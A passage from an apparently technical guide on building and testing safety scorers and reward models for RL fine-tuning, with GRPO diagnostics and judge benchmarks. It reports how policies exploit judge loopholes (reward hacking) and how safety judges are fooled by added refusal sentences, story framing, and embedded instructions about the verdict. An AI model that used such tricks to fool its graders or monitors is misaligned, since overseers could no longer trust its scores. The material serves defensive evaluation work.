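Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model before the policy in both safety-trained versions, so this table shows the value of the targeted data, not of the repair order. In a separate experiment that tests the reward model's effect more directly, they trained the policy on 3,000 targeted prompts with the unrepaired reward model. This policy scored 86% on HarmBench and 94% on StrongReject. The full method scored 95% and 97%, but with 4,000 examples.

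The difference in data probably doesn't explain the whole gain on HarmBench. With only 2,000 examples, the full method scored 91%, five points more than the policy trained with the unrepaired reward model. The two sample counts may not be strictly comparable, and no run tested repairing the policy before the reward model. The results still support repairing a faulty reward model before using more compute on the policy.

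When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, the rate at which they found failures fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This is encouraging, but they used the same attack method both times, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of failure. Their approach covers single text prompts and doesn't aim to stop attacks that append optimized strings of characters.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

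A scorer can rank every response correctly and still train the model poorly. Suppose it scores the refusal 0.99, the safe partial help 0.98, the partial leak 0.97 and the complete phone script 0.96. The order is right, but a method that uses the raw differences between scores gets very little signal from them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They consider ordinary policy-gradient training with exact gradients and very small steps. If the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write, the gradient is small and stays small for a long time. The time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

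$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is the square of the reward spread, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is.

A second theorem covers a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one very good response well above the others.

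In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, for six epochs on general chat prompts. They used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five imperfect reward models on its judgments, varying the proportion of responses written by Pythia. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a small spread. They had first put all the scores on a common scale. The table lists five of the seven reward models. Accuracy is the share of pairs of Pythia's responses that a reward model ranked correctly.

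| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half of the data from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| No data from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models with higher reward variance. In the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model even did better than ArmoRM itself. The gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The exact values mean little because they cover only six reward models, the five imperfect ones and the compressed one, which was built to demonstrate the effect.

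Accuracy still matters in longer runs. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the spread of the scores makes no difference and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best, because the method only selects the highest-scoring response.

The effect also depends on the training algorithm. The main experiment used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under RLOO, the refusal's advantage is 0.02 with the compressed phone-script scores and 0.63, about 32 times as large, with the scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 used earlier. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which removes most of this difference and gives the refusal an advantage of 1.34 with the compressed scores.

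The spread of scores still matters under GRPO. If the scorer's random error on each response is about 0.02, differences of 0.01 are mostly noise, which the division enlarges too. Rounding to one decimal place would remove the noise but also turn all four scores into 1.0. The spread is therefore useful only if it comes from real differences in safety that are larger than the scorer's random errors.

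A scorer that separates one policy's responses well may give nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied with the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the largest spread for every policy, and training with it produced the biggest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

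## Testing a scorer before training

A developer can find many scorer faults before the full training run. Code checks come first because they take minutes and catch placeholders, reversed signs and bad default values. Next, the developer compares the scorer's output with hand labels on the policy's own responses, to measure how often the scorer is wrong and on which kinds of response. The last test is a short pilot run, in which a second judge also scores the responses but its scores are never used as the reward.

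### Code checks that a placeholder fails

The first check uses about twenty prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response. The scorer has to give the safe response a clearly higher score. This function runs that check and two others at the start of every training job, so a forgotten stub stops the run:

```python
def check_scorer(pairs, swaps, junk, margin=0.3):
    for prompt, safe, unsafe in pairs:
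        assert safety_score(prompt, safe) > safety_score(prompt, unsafe) + margin
    for text, good_prompt, bad_prompt in swaps:
        assert safety_score(good_prompt, text) > safety_score(bad_prompt, text) + margin
    for prompt, acceptable, text in junk:
        assert total_reward(prompt, text) < total_reward(prompt, acceptable)
```

A constant stub fails on the first pair, whatever value it returns, and so does a scorer with its sign reversed. A scorer that flips a coin for each response ranks a pair correctly one time in four, so its chance of passing all twenty is about one in a trillion. Other bad scorers fail only if the developer chooses the pairs with them in mind. A length rule like Swift's "dummy" reward could pass if every unsafe response were short, so some should be long. To catch a keyword matcher, the set needs an unsafe response that opens with a refusal and a safe one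 that contains no stock refusal phrase.

The second loop keeps the response and swaps the prompt. The earlier "Avoid the chicken" review, for example, should score lower with the café owner's prompt than with the sick customer's. A scorer that never receives the prompt can't pass this test. The swap works only where the harm depends on the request, since a review that prints someone's home address should score badly with either prompt.

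The third loop tests empty, truncated and garbled responses. It calls the total reward function because a scorer that measures only harm gives harmless junk a 1. LLM judges are surprisingly bad at rejecting such responses, even when they are supposed to check for a correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference solution and a worthless response. A single blank space fooled one specialized judge on 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics test. The words "Thought process:" alone fooled two open models with roughly 70 billion parameters on well over half the questions in several tests. The problem first came up during training, when a policy collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens that the judge kept accepting.

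Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by retraining a judge with 20,000 extra examples, each a solution's opening sentence labeled "wrong". A developer of a safety scorer can start with a simpler rule that gives empty or unfinished responses the lowest reward before any model scores them.

Truncation needs separate tests. The developer can cut a known unsafe response at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length, label each piece by hand, and check that the scorer doesn't pass pieces that already contain usable detail. The scorer may also truncate its own input and so miss a harmful passage near the end of a long response. The developer can check for this by placing the same harmful passage at the beginning, middle and end of a long harmless text and comparing the scores.

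### What the function returns when scoring fails

A real scorer sometimes times out or returns text that the code can't parse. Many programs then fall back on a default number, which becomes the reward for whatever caused the failure.

| Value returned on failure | What it teaches |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | To write responses that break the scorer |
| 0.0 | To avoid whatever breaks the scorer, including long but good answers |
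| 0.5 | To break the scorer when the other responses are harmful, and to avoid breaking it when they are safe |
| None, after a retry | Nothing directly, because the response leaves the group |

GRPO turns the neutral value into an extreme advantage. If three harmful responses score 0 and a fourth gets 0.5 because the judge timed out, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect refusal would have. If the other three are good refusals that score 1, the same 0.5 gives an advantage of −1.73.

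Projects differ in how they handle scoring failures. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives an invalid judge output a reward of zero, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) usually does the same, so that a parsing error can't earn credit. *CogEvol* (2026) uses a neutral default but flags the request for later filtering, and sends a duplicate request if the judge hasn't replied within 32 seconds. Its tests had almost no failures, so the default had little effect. *QwenGyre* (2026) excludes missing scores from training instead of treating them as zeros. *Sandman* (2026) retries after errors in the system that runs its agents and never records those errors as zeros.

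Excluding the response is the best of these policies, and *WebGrader* (2026) has figures that help explain why. Its grader tests websites that a model has written, and 2,159 of 12,124 verdicts came back as inconclusive. In 1,784 of those cases, the website lacked the control or behaviour that the test needed, so *WebGrader* counted them as failures. It blamed the other 375 on the grader and left them out. Scoring those 375 as zero would have lowered the average reward by only 0.0121, which nobody would notice on a chart. But it would have changed the order of at least one pair of responses in 19.21% of the groups, and GRPO learns from that order. (The best response in the group rarely changed.)

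A safety developer should make the same distinction. The policy causes an unfinished answer, which can fairly get the lowest reward, but it doesn't cause a server overload. A response that breaks the judge's output format, perhaps because it contains brackets or text that looks like a verdict, is harder to classify. Excluding it neither rewards nor penalizes the policy. The developer should therefore compare how often scoring fails for safe and unsafe responses. If it fails more often for unsafe ones, the parser needs fixing before training starts.

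To test how the scorer handles failures, the developer can switch off the judge's server, set the timeout to a millisecond, and replace the judge's output with nonsense. Each time, the function should raise an error or return a marker that the training code recognizes, never an ordinary number. Other people's software can also apply defaults that the developer doesn't notice. In *Sandman*, a request without a timeout silently got a limit of 300 seconds, which cut off test runs that would have passed. Regrading with a limit of 1,800 seconds restored the passes, and the start-up checks now reject a request that omits the setting.

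### A labelled test set from the policy's own responses

A scorer that passes the code checks can still misjudge a tenth of the policy's responses. To measure the error rate, the developer samples responses from the policy about to be trained, using the kinds of prompts that will appear in training, and has people label them without seeing the scorer's scores. One response per prompt is best, because the scorer tends to make the same error on responses to the same prompt, so eight of them provide less information than responses to eight different prompts.

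Which responses the developer labels matters as much as how many. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses, and the scorer passes 800 and flags 200. The developer labels 100 from each group and finds 90 unsafe responses among the flagged ones and 5 among the passed ones. Each labelled response represents eight in the passed group but only two in the flagged group. Scaled up, the scorer caught 180 unsafe responses and missed 40, so the missed-harm rate is 18.2% and the false-alarm rate is 2.6%. Without scaling, the same labels would give rates of 5.3% and 9.5%. A developer who labels only flagged responses can't estimate missed harm.

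The labels need checking too, and having a second person label part of the set shows how often people agree. Even established benchmarks contain errors. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who relabelled 145 items from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks and replies, agreed with the original label on 133. Many of the disputed replies appeared to refuse while playing a role but contained usable harmful content. With label noise of about 8%, a measured error rate of 5% is not a reliable estimate of the scorer's true error rate.

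A developer who uses some of the labels to adjust a judge's instructions or a threshold needs different ones for the final test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tuned a judge on 15 software projects until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the judge matched them 51.9% of the time with the same instructions. The task wasn't safety, but agreement can drop in the same way for any judge whose instructions were adjusted by trial and error.

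The developer then splits the test set by type of harm, type of attack, style and language. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) is a useful model for the first two. This Chinese benchmark has 538 plain queries and 8,877 adversarial versions made with 21 attack methods, and it counts both false positives and false negatives by the judge. It has no benign queries, so a developer who copies its design should add some.

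Language slices should contain text written by native speakers, including local slang. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on such text in five languages, mostly using prompts alone. For 194 English prompts about terms from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations didn't help consistently with regional terms in the other languages, probably because most of the judges already knew them.

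When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the same study, the judges mostly kept applying their own definition. This is the more serious problem for anyone who plans to write a custom policy into a judge's instructions. The test set should therefore include cases on which the developer's policy differs from common practice, such as violent scenes that a publisher of crime fiction might allow but a general chatbot would not. If the judge gives these cases the same labels under the publisher's policy and a generic one, it isn't using the publisher's policy.

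### Error rates and J in each slice

Suppose the test set has 200 responses, 100 unsafe and 100 safe by the human labels. The scorer misses 10 of the unsafe ones and flags 5 of the safe ones, so the missed-harm rate $m$ is 0.10, the false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.05 and J is 0.85. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for an error rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ responses:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

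With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, missed harm is between 5.5% and 17.4% and false alarms are between 2.2% and 11.2%. To get an interval for J, the developer combines the distances from each estimate to the ends of its interval:

$$J_{\text{low}} = J - \sqrt{(m_{\text{high}} - m)^2 + (f_{\text{high}} - f)^2}, \qquad J_{\text{high}} = J + \sqrt{(m - m_{\text{low}})^2 + (f - f_{\text{low}})^2}$$

The distances for the lower end are 0.074 and 0.062, so J is between 0.75 and 0.90. This range is narrow enough to tell a good scorer from a poor one, but not to choose between two good ones.

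Estimates for individual slices are much less certain. If the 200 responses cover ten slices equally, each slice has about ten unsafe responses. A scorer that catches all ten could still have a missed-harm rate as high as 28%. With 100 unsafe responses and no misses, the upper limit is 3.7%. A sensible minimum is therefore 200 labeled responses for each slice that matters, half of them unsafe. When the policy is already fairly safe, finding 100 unsafe responses may require sampling thousands.

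The next table shows why a scorer is worth testing before training. The first row is the scorer above, the second is the same scorer with its missed-harm rate raised by 0.24, and the third is a slice of the data where the scorer misses all harm. The last column gives the expected difference in GRPO advantage between safe and unsafe responses when 30% of responses are unsafe.

| Slice | Missed-harm rate | False-alarm rate | J | Expected advantage gap |
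|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | +1.85 |
| Unfamiliar style | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.61 | +1.44 |
| Manipulated responses | 1.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.27 |

On the third slice, GRPO reinforces harmful responses. But if only 5% of the unsafe responses are manipulated and the rest are ordinary, the overall J is still about 0.8.

There is no established minimum J for safety training. A cautious developer would train only on slices where the lower end of the interval is well above zero, and would repair the scorer or add a second one for the rest.

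### Why public benchmark scores are not enough

The increase of 0.24 comes from an experiment in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), which tested four open safety judges on 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them labelled unsafe by a majority of three human annotators. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story without changing its meaning. People labelled the new versions, and their labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases. In a second experiment, the researchers left the harmful text intact and added text designed to mislead the judge. The table gives the missed-harm rate and J for the original responses, the stories, and responses with harmless text before and after them.

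| Judge | Original: missed | J | Story: missed | J | Text added: missed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

WildGuard, Liu and colleagues' main training reward, was the best of the four on the original responses. With the added text, it classified every response as safe, which makes it a constant placeholder for those responses. The HarmBench classifier was robust to this manipulation, but a much longer addition of at least 8,000 characters raised its missed-harm rate to 0.94.

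A general-purpose judge did even worse when the added text included instructions about the verdict. Its missed-harm rate rose from 0.06 to 0.90 and its false-alarm rate from 0.16 to 0.90, so J fell from 0.78 to −0.80. Training on those examples would have pushed the model toward harmful responses almost as efficiently as the working judge pushed it toward safe ones.

These rates are rough because each miss among the 50 unsafe responses adds 0.02 to the miss rate, but the complete failures are too large to be chance. On stories, WildGuard's misses rose from one to six while its false alarms fell, so J barely moved. This is a good reason to report both error rates next to J.

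*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on outputs from real attacks. It ran five attack methods, including plain requests, against four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a five-point scale. To compare the judges fairly, the paper then built a subset of 2,746 outputs in which each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

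The four judges, which included Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, were on average only slightly better than guessing. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on outputs from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so J was −0.10 and 0.16, respectively. Moving the threshold did not help much. On the Llama outputs, another judge ranked a harmful output above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

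A guard model is likely to be more accurate in ordinary training than these near-chance results suggest, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. By the reported counts, the annotators judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful. They also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, and some judges may apply a different rule. The experiment shows that judges do poorly on hard cases and that the size of the problem depends on which model wrote the response, which is the reason to label responses from the policy itself.

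*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers two test sets. One keeps the 41 requests whose outputs were easiest to judge, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This set suits comparisons between attacks, but it would make a scorer look more accurate than it is. The other contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges got right, and it is a good additional test for a scorer.

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a scorer without new labels, by changing the style of responses whose labels are already known. Zhou, Ye and colleagues added fixed sentences before or after 600 replies and counted how often eight judges changed a correct verdict. Adding a sentence of refusal before unchanged harmful text made GPT-4o-mini judge as safe 19.9% of the replies it had previously flagged. Random variation can't explain the effect, because when GPT-4o-mini scored each original reply three times,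 its verdicts varied on only 0.5% of them. An educational preface changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, while no added sentence changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

The weakness came partly from the instructions. The 19.9% fell to 1.7% with a shorter rubric that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content. The original rubric had already warned about refusals followed by harmful detail, so developers have to test whether such a warning works. Errors also clustered by topic, with the refusal sentence changing 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware.

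A complete list of a scorer's weaknesses doesn't show which one the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a trick's exposure, the average number of times per training step that the policy uses the trick and the scorer wrongly rewards it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that the scorer accepts 90% of the time but the policy uses in 0.1% of responses has an exposure of 0.23. One that the scorer accepts 50% of the time and the policy uses in 3% of responses has an exposure of 3.84, so it should become dominant first.

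One study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with seven different judges. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited its judge, the first trick it exploited had the highest exposure, but that trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's ordinary accuracy didn't predict whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one run in three for a judge that was 93.3% accurate.

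The policy almost never used these tricks on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them occasionally. The method also covers only patterns that somebody has thought to look for, and a different trick sometimes became dominant later in the run. A developer can still use it to set a sensible order for repairs by sampling a few thousand responses, counting each suspicious pattern, and multiplying each count by the rate at which the scorer passes harmful examples of that pattern.

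### A pilot run and a held-out judge

A pilot of 50 to 100 steps with the real scorer tests whether the whole system moves the policy in the right direction. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts should become less common, and refusals of benign prompts should not increase much. A second pilot with the safety score fixed at 1.0 is a useful control. If the policy changes the same way in both pilots, something other than the safety scorer, such as a formatting bonus, is causing the change.

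The developer should then label another 200 responses, this time from the end of the pilot, and calculate the error rates again. A drop in J would be an early sign that training has pushed the policy toward responses the scorer misclassifies.

A scorer that does well in a short pilot can still fail in a longer run. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, so a 100-step pilot would have shown only improvement. After that, GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing, to 72%, while Claude's fell from its peak of 31.2%.

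The second model in that experiment is a held-out judge, a safety evaluator that never supplies the training reward. It can be slower and more expensive because it grades only a sample. Yang and colleagues say theirs costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. They also caution against reading much into the size of the gap between the two scores, since one judge may be stricter. The developer should watch for one score rising while the other falls, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause.

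A held-out judge should come from a different model family than the scorer and should not be trained on the scorer's labels. Even then, the two may make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that when all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge was right only 17 to 30% of the time. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The labelled test set can be used to measure how much the scorer's errors overlap with those of a candidate held-out judge. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 unsafe responses. If their errors were independent, they would have about one miss in common. A judge that misses seven of the same ten will rarely detect when the policy exploits the scorer. A judge with a slightly higher error rate but different errors would be a better choice.

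The held-out judge is no longer an independent check if the developer uses it for every decision. A developer who runs twenty pilots and keeps the one the judge rates highest is also selecting for the judge's mistakes, so the final choice between scorers should be based on fresh human labels.

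## Checking during training that the reward still carries information

A scorer that passes every test before training can still stop being useful during a run. Its server may fail and return a default value, or the policy may start producing responses to a prompt that all get the same score. A developer can't detect either problem from the average reward or the loss, and should instead track how often responses to the same prompt get the same safety score. Successful training also produces ties, so the developer needs evidence from outside the scorer to interpret this figure.

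### Average reward and loss

A constant stub puts the average reward at its final value from the first step, which is suspicious. A failure late in training is harder to notice. If a working scorer breaks when the average safety score is 0.96 and then returns 1.0 for everything, the change looks like a small improvement on the chart.

The loss is even less informative. By default, TRL makes one update per batch of responses, so the policy that wrote the responses is the same one that the update starts from, and every ratio $\rho_i$ is 1. The advantages in a group add up to zero, which leaves only the KL term:

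$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

A healthy GRPO run can have a loss of almost exactly zero while the policy learns, because each advantage multiplies a different gradient direction and the total gradient is not zero. A user worried about this in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, and another member checked the numbers. The final KL distance was 0.00055, and multiplying it by a $\beta$ of 0.04 gave 0.000022, almost exactly the final loss. The gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the model was changing.

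The loss formula in TRL's documentation weights each response by its length, so the loss can move away from zero when responses differ in length. If a 200-token response has an advantage of +1 and a 100-token response has −1, the loss is −(200 − 100) / 300, or −0.33, which shows only that the longer response scored higher. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to reading training charts, warns that a falling loss can mean that the advantages have shrunk and the model is getting worse.

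### More telling measurements

The gradient norm, or the overall size of the gradient, is zero from the first step under a constant reward. If the reward becomes constant later and $\beta$ is 0, the norm immediately drops to zero, but the policy keeps moving briefly because common optimizers average recent gradients. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, about an eighth of that average remains after 20 steps.

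In *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, Lambert advises that the KL distance from the starting model should increase gradually and not explode. Under a constant reward, it stays at zero. TRL records this distance only if $\beta$ is nonzero, so the default settings produce no KL chart. A tiny $\beta$ restores the chart but requires keeping the reference model in memory, which takes about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. A less demanding test is to have the starting model and the latest checkpoint answer fifty fixed prompts without random sampling. If the answers are practically identical after a hundred steps, the policy has barely changed.

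The most direct evidence is the reward spread within each group of responses to the same prompt. TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` reports the share of samples in the batch whose group has zero spread. `reward_std` is the standard deviation over the whole batch, so it can look normal when GRPO has nothing to learn from. For example, if every response to one prompt scores 1 and every response to another scores 0, the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, but both groups have zero spread.

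Even the zero-spread share can miss a constant safety score when the reward combines it with other scores. If a placeholder safety score is combined with a working helpfulness score, the total still varies within each group, so the zero-spread share, the gradient norm and the KL distance all look normal while the policy learns to comply. TRL also reports a mean and standard deviation for each reward function, and the placeholder's standard deviation is exactly zero, but this is visible only if the developer registers safety and helpfulness as separate functions. If one function multiplies the scores or applies a gate, the code should log the safety score separately, along with that score's zero-spread share on adversarial prompts.

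A scorer can also be nearly constant. For example, a guard model might give four responses scores of 0.9997, 0.9998, 0.9998 and 0.9999. The spread of these scores isn't zero, so TRL doesn't count the group as tied, and GRPO magnifies the differences even if they are only noise. A developer with a graded scorer should also count groups whose spread is smaller than the scorer's random error.

The table shows what to expect when the safety score is the only reward and $\beta$ is zero or very small.

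| Measurement | Constant reward | Solved prompt set | Policy that refuses everything | Healthy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score | Same value from the first step | Rises, then stays near 1 | Rises, then stays near 1 | Rises gradually |
| Loss | 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Groups with zero spread | 100% from the first step | Climbs towards 100% | Climbs towards 100% | Well below 100%, often rising |
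| Gradient norm | 0 | Falls, with occasional jumps | Falls, with occasional jumps | Clearly above 0 |
| KL distance | 0 | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | Rises gradually |
| Refusals of benign prompts | As before training | Low | Nearly all | Low and steady |
| Held-out judge's safety score | As before training | High | High | Rises |

A solved prompt set and a policy that refuses everything differ in only one row, and that measurement needs benign prompts. A high zero-spread share is also less alarming than it sounds. If a yes-or-no scorer passes each response with probability $p$, the chance that a whole group ties is

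$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, the chance that all responses in a group get the same reward is under 1% when half the responses pass, 43% when 90% pass and 92% when 99% pass. A policy that has become very safe will therefore produce mostly tied groups.

### The Ministral-3B runs

Pappas treats the zero-spread share as the main warning sign. His self-published account describes two GRPO runs that trained Ministral-3B, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, with the keyword reward described earlier. He considers a run to be dying when the share passes 50% and dead when it passes 80%. The last two rows of this table are calculated from his reward function.

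| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Original chat model | Same model after imitating refusals |
| Malicious prompts | 68% | About half |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 4 |
| Final training reward | 0.955 | 0.492 |
| Last reward on evaluation prompts | 1.037 | 0.230 |
| Groups with zero spread, training | 95.0% | 17.5% |
| Groups with zero spread, evaluation | 78.8% | 8.1% |
| Responses that hit the length limit | 95.1% | 48.2% |
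| Average length in tokens | 187 | 130 |
| Reward for refusing everything | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Highest possible reward | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Pappas concludes that run 1 collapsed into giving the shortest possible refusal to every prompt, and that run 2's lower reward is the more trustworthy result. He also says run 1 had no signal in 95% of its training steps, but that figure is a share of samples, so many steps probably still contained a group whose rewards varied.

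His own reward function contradicts the idea of total refusal. A refusal earns 1.2 on a malicious prompt and −0.6 on a benign one, so refusing everything would earn

$$0.68 \times 1.2 - 0.32 \times 0.6 \approx 0.62$$

Pappas gives a similar figure, but run 1 ended with a reward of 0.955. Even if the policy refused every malicious prompt, it must have answered at least 54% of the benign ones to earn that reward. For the evaluation reward of 1.037, the minimum is 68%, assuming the same mix of prompts.

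The response lengths don't fit short refusals either. Responses averaged 187 tokens, and nearly all reached the length limit. Training didn't cause this, since 86% of responses already hit the limit at step 10. The average fell to 102 tokens around step 1,000, where short refusals are more plausible, but then rose again.

The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 3.15 to about 2.2. Pappas counts this as evidence of collapse, yet he regards a lower entropy of 1.82 as healthy in the model trained to imitate refusals.

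Zero spread can also occur when a policy has learned to satisfy the reward function. A benign answer earns its full length bonus at 500 characters, which a 187-token answer normally exceeds, so all such answers score exactly 1.3 unless they contain a word from the unsafe list. Clean refusals of a malicious prompt all score 1.2. Almost all scores would therefore be tied if the policy refused malicious prompts and answered benign ones.

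Even with the later tests of run 1's model, the published numbers don't show whether its policy was good, bad or merely effective at producing keywords. The model answered 478 of 482 benign prompts without a refusal phrase, which rules out total refusal in those tests. But the detector found refusal phrases in only 58 of its 518 responses to malicious prompts. If the model had behaved the same way on the evaluation prompts during training, it would have earned at most about −0.2, far below 1.037. The discrepancy may have arisen because the phrase lists differed, or because the faulty "I can" entry was still in the reward during run 1. Separate averages for malicious and benign prompts would have resolved much of this uncertainty during the run.

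In Run 2, by contrast, rewards varied within groups, so GRPO had differences to learn from, but there is little sign that the policy improved. The training reward was 0.356 at step 10 and 0.223 at step 1,490, though single readings are noisy. The last evaluation reward, 0.230, is lower than the 0.30 that a policy would earn by refusing everything, if the evaluation prompts were also evenly split. A low zero-spread share therefore shows that rewards differ within groups, but those differences may not teach the policy anything useful.

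Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that roughly 30% to 99% of the prompts in each batch had zero reward spread in mathematics runs that still produced capable models. The thresholds of 50% and 80% are therefore poor rules for stopping a run, but a share above 50% is a good reason to look at the responses.

### Restoring the reward spread

When the scorer works but gives every response in most groups the same score, the simplest remedy is to drop the prompts for those tied groups, as the Qwen Team did before its Qwen3Guard experiment. He et al. tested this while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Dropping tied groups raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% with ordinary GRPO to 67.1%, but used only 62.4% of the generated responses. Resampling until the batch contained enough groups with differing scores raised accuracy to 68.3% but took 1.8 times as much computation.

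Resampling can require many more responses when the prompts are hard. In Le and colleagues' larger experiment, the policy at first solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch. The resampling run needed 5.3 times as many responses as ordinary GRPO to make the same number of updates. It averaged 49.6% accuracy on six tests, compared with 49.9% for GRPO.

Filtering has an extra risk in safety training. If the developer drops prompts that always produce safe responses, a later loss of safety on those prompts would go unnoticed, so the developer should keep testing them. Prompts that always produce harmful responses need the most attention, and dropping them leaves the fault in place. Written examples of safe answers are a better remedy for these prompts.

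Other methods try to make the responses differ. Larger groups tie less often, but with diminishing returns. If 97% of responses pass, ties occur in 78% of groups of eight, 61% of groups of sixteen and 38% of groups of thirty-two. Harder adversarial prompts work better once the policy handles the existing ones, and a co-trained attacker can supply them. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, based on each prompt's history, and reports better results on mathematics. Graded scores can separate responses that a yes-or-no scorer treats alike, but they risk magnifying noise, as described earlier.

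AVSPO, by He and colleagues, is one of two recent methods that learn directly from tied groups. It adds made-up rewards to those groups. AVSPO cut the share of tied groups by about 60%, and average accuracy was about 4 to 6 points higher than with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with AVSPO reached 74.1% on MATH-500.

Those gains are relative to GRPO, which made the models worse at some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 86.3% before training, 65.3% after training with GRPO, and 69.7% after training with AVSPO instead. Five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K after AVSPO than before training.

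He et al. also found that the share of tied groups in the first 100 steps predicted final accuracy across 245 configurations, explaining 62% of the variation. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect both ties and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show how much removing ties would raise accuracy.

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, gives each token in a tied group its own advantage, based on the entropy $H_t$ at that position:

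$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all rewards are equal and positive} \\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_k - H_t) & \text{if all rewards are equal and zero or less} \end{cases}$$

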